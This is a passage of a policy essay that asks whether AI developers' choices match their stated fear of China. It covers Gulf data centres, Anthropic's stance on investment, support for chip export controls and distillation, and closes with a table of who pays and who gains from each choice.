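Critics can point out that Altman had described a contest between democratic and authoritarian governments, and neither host is a democracy. Running a model also requires a copy of its weights on site, where a foreign government could pressure the staff, search the building or interfere with deliveries. Chips abroad can also reach China. Quartz (2026) reports that a White House official accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand.

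Supporters reply that the Gulf states will find a partner to build data centres with anyway, and that an American one is better than China's Huawei. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested in it in 2024. The region can also supply money and electricity quickly, which matters to a developer that believes it is in a race.

Whether these projects contradict the stated fear depends on which models the developers put there. Running an old model for local customers would risk little, even in a building that a foreign agency could enter. Storing the weights of their best models there would require defences against the host government as well as China. The developers could answer much of the criticism by saying which models they will keep out of the Gulf and who will control the encryption keys.

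Anthropic's position is mixed too. Amodei's 2026 essay lists undemocratic countries with large data centres among the dangers. In a 2025 memo that leaked to Wired, he opposed building large training centres in the Gulf but accepted that Anthropic would seek investment from the region. Taking the money is less risky than keeping model weights there, because an investor without control can't just take a model. But it still makes Anthropic partly dependent on the kind of government it worries about.

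### Supporting limits on chip exports

Limits on chip exports directly burden Chinese rivals. Lambert thinks restricting chip sales would do far more than fighting distillation, and Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation itself requires advanced chips. A developer that fears China therefore has good reason to support the limits.

But most developers would lose little by supporting chip export controls. Nvidia loses the sales, and American developers may find chips easier to get with fewer competing buyers. Google is a partial exception because it designs its own chips and might want to sell them abroad. Anthropic has lost some goodwill. In January 2026 Amodei compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, two months after Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in his company. He risked offending a major supplier and investor, although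 Nvidia also had reasons to keep Anthropic as a customer.

A developer's support for limits on its own sales would be better evidence that it fears rivals. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A developer that asked for strict identity checks on every company's customers, including its own, would be accepting limits on its own sales as well as making such distillation harder.

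The table compares these choices, assuming that the developer has named China as the rival it fears.

| Choice | Who pays | Who gains | What it says about the stated fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting and blocking distillers | The developer, and honest customers it blocks by mistake | The developer, through less copying | Weak support, because it also protects sales |
| Keeping a dangerous model from general release | The developer, in lost sales | The public, and the developer if it avoids a disaster | Strong support if many customers would have bought it |
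| Publishing an older model's weights | The developer, if customers stop paying for access | Users everywhere, including in China | Little either way |
| Publishing the best model's weights | The developer and American competitors | Users everywhere, especially well-equipped rivals | Strong evidence against a fear of theft, unless the developer thinks theft is unavoidable |
| Refusing Chinese-owned customers | The developer and those customers | Competitors that still serve them | Strong support if the lost revenue is large and the developer enforces the ban |
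| Running models in the Gulf | The public, if weights leak | The developer and the host state | Evidence against the fear if the best weights go there with weak protection |
| Supporting chip export controls | Nvidia and Chinese buyers | American developers that buy chips | Weak support, somewhat stronger if it angers a supplier |
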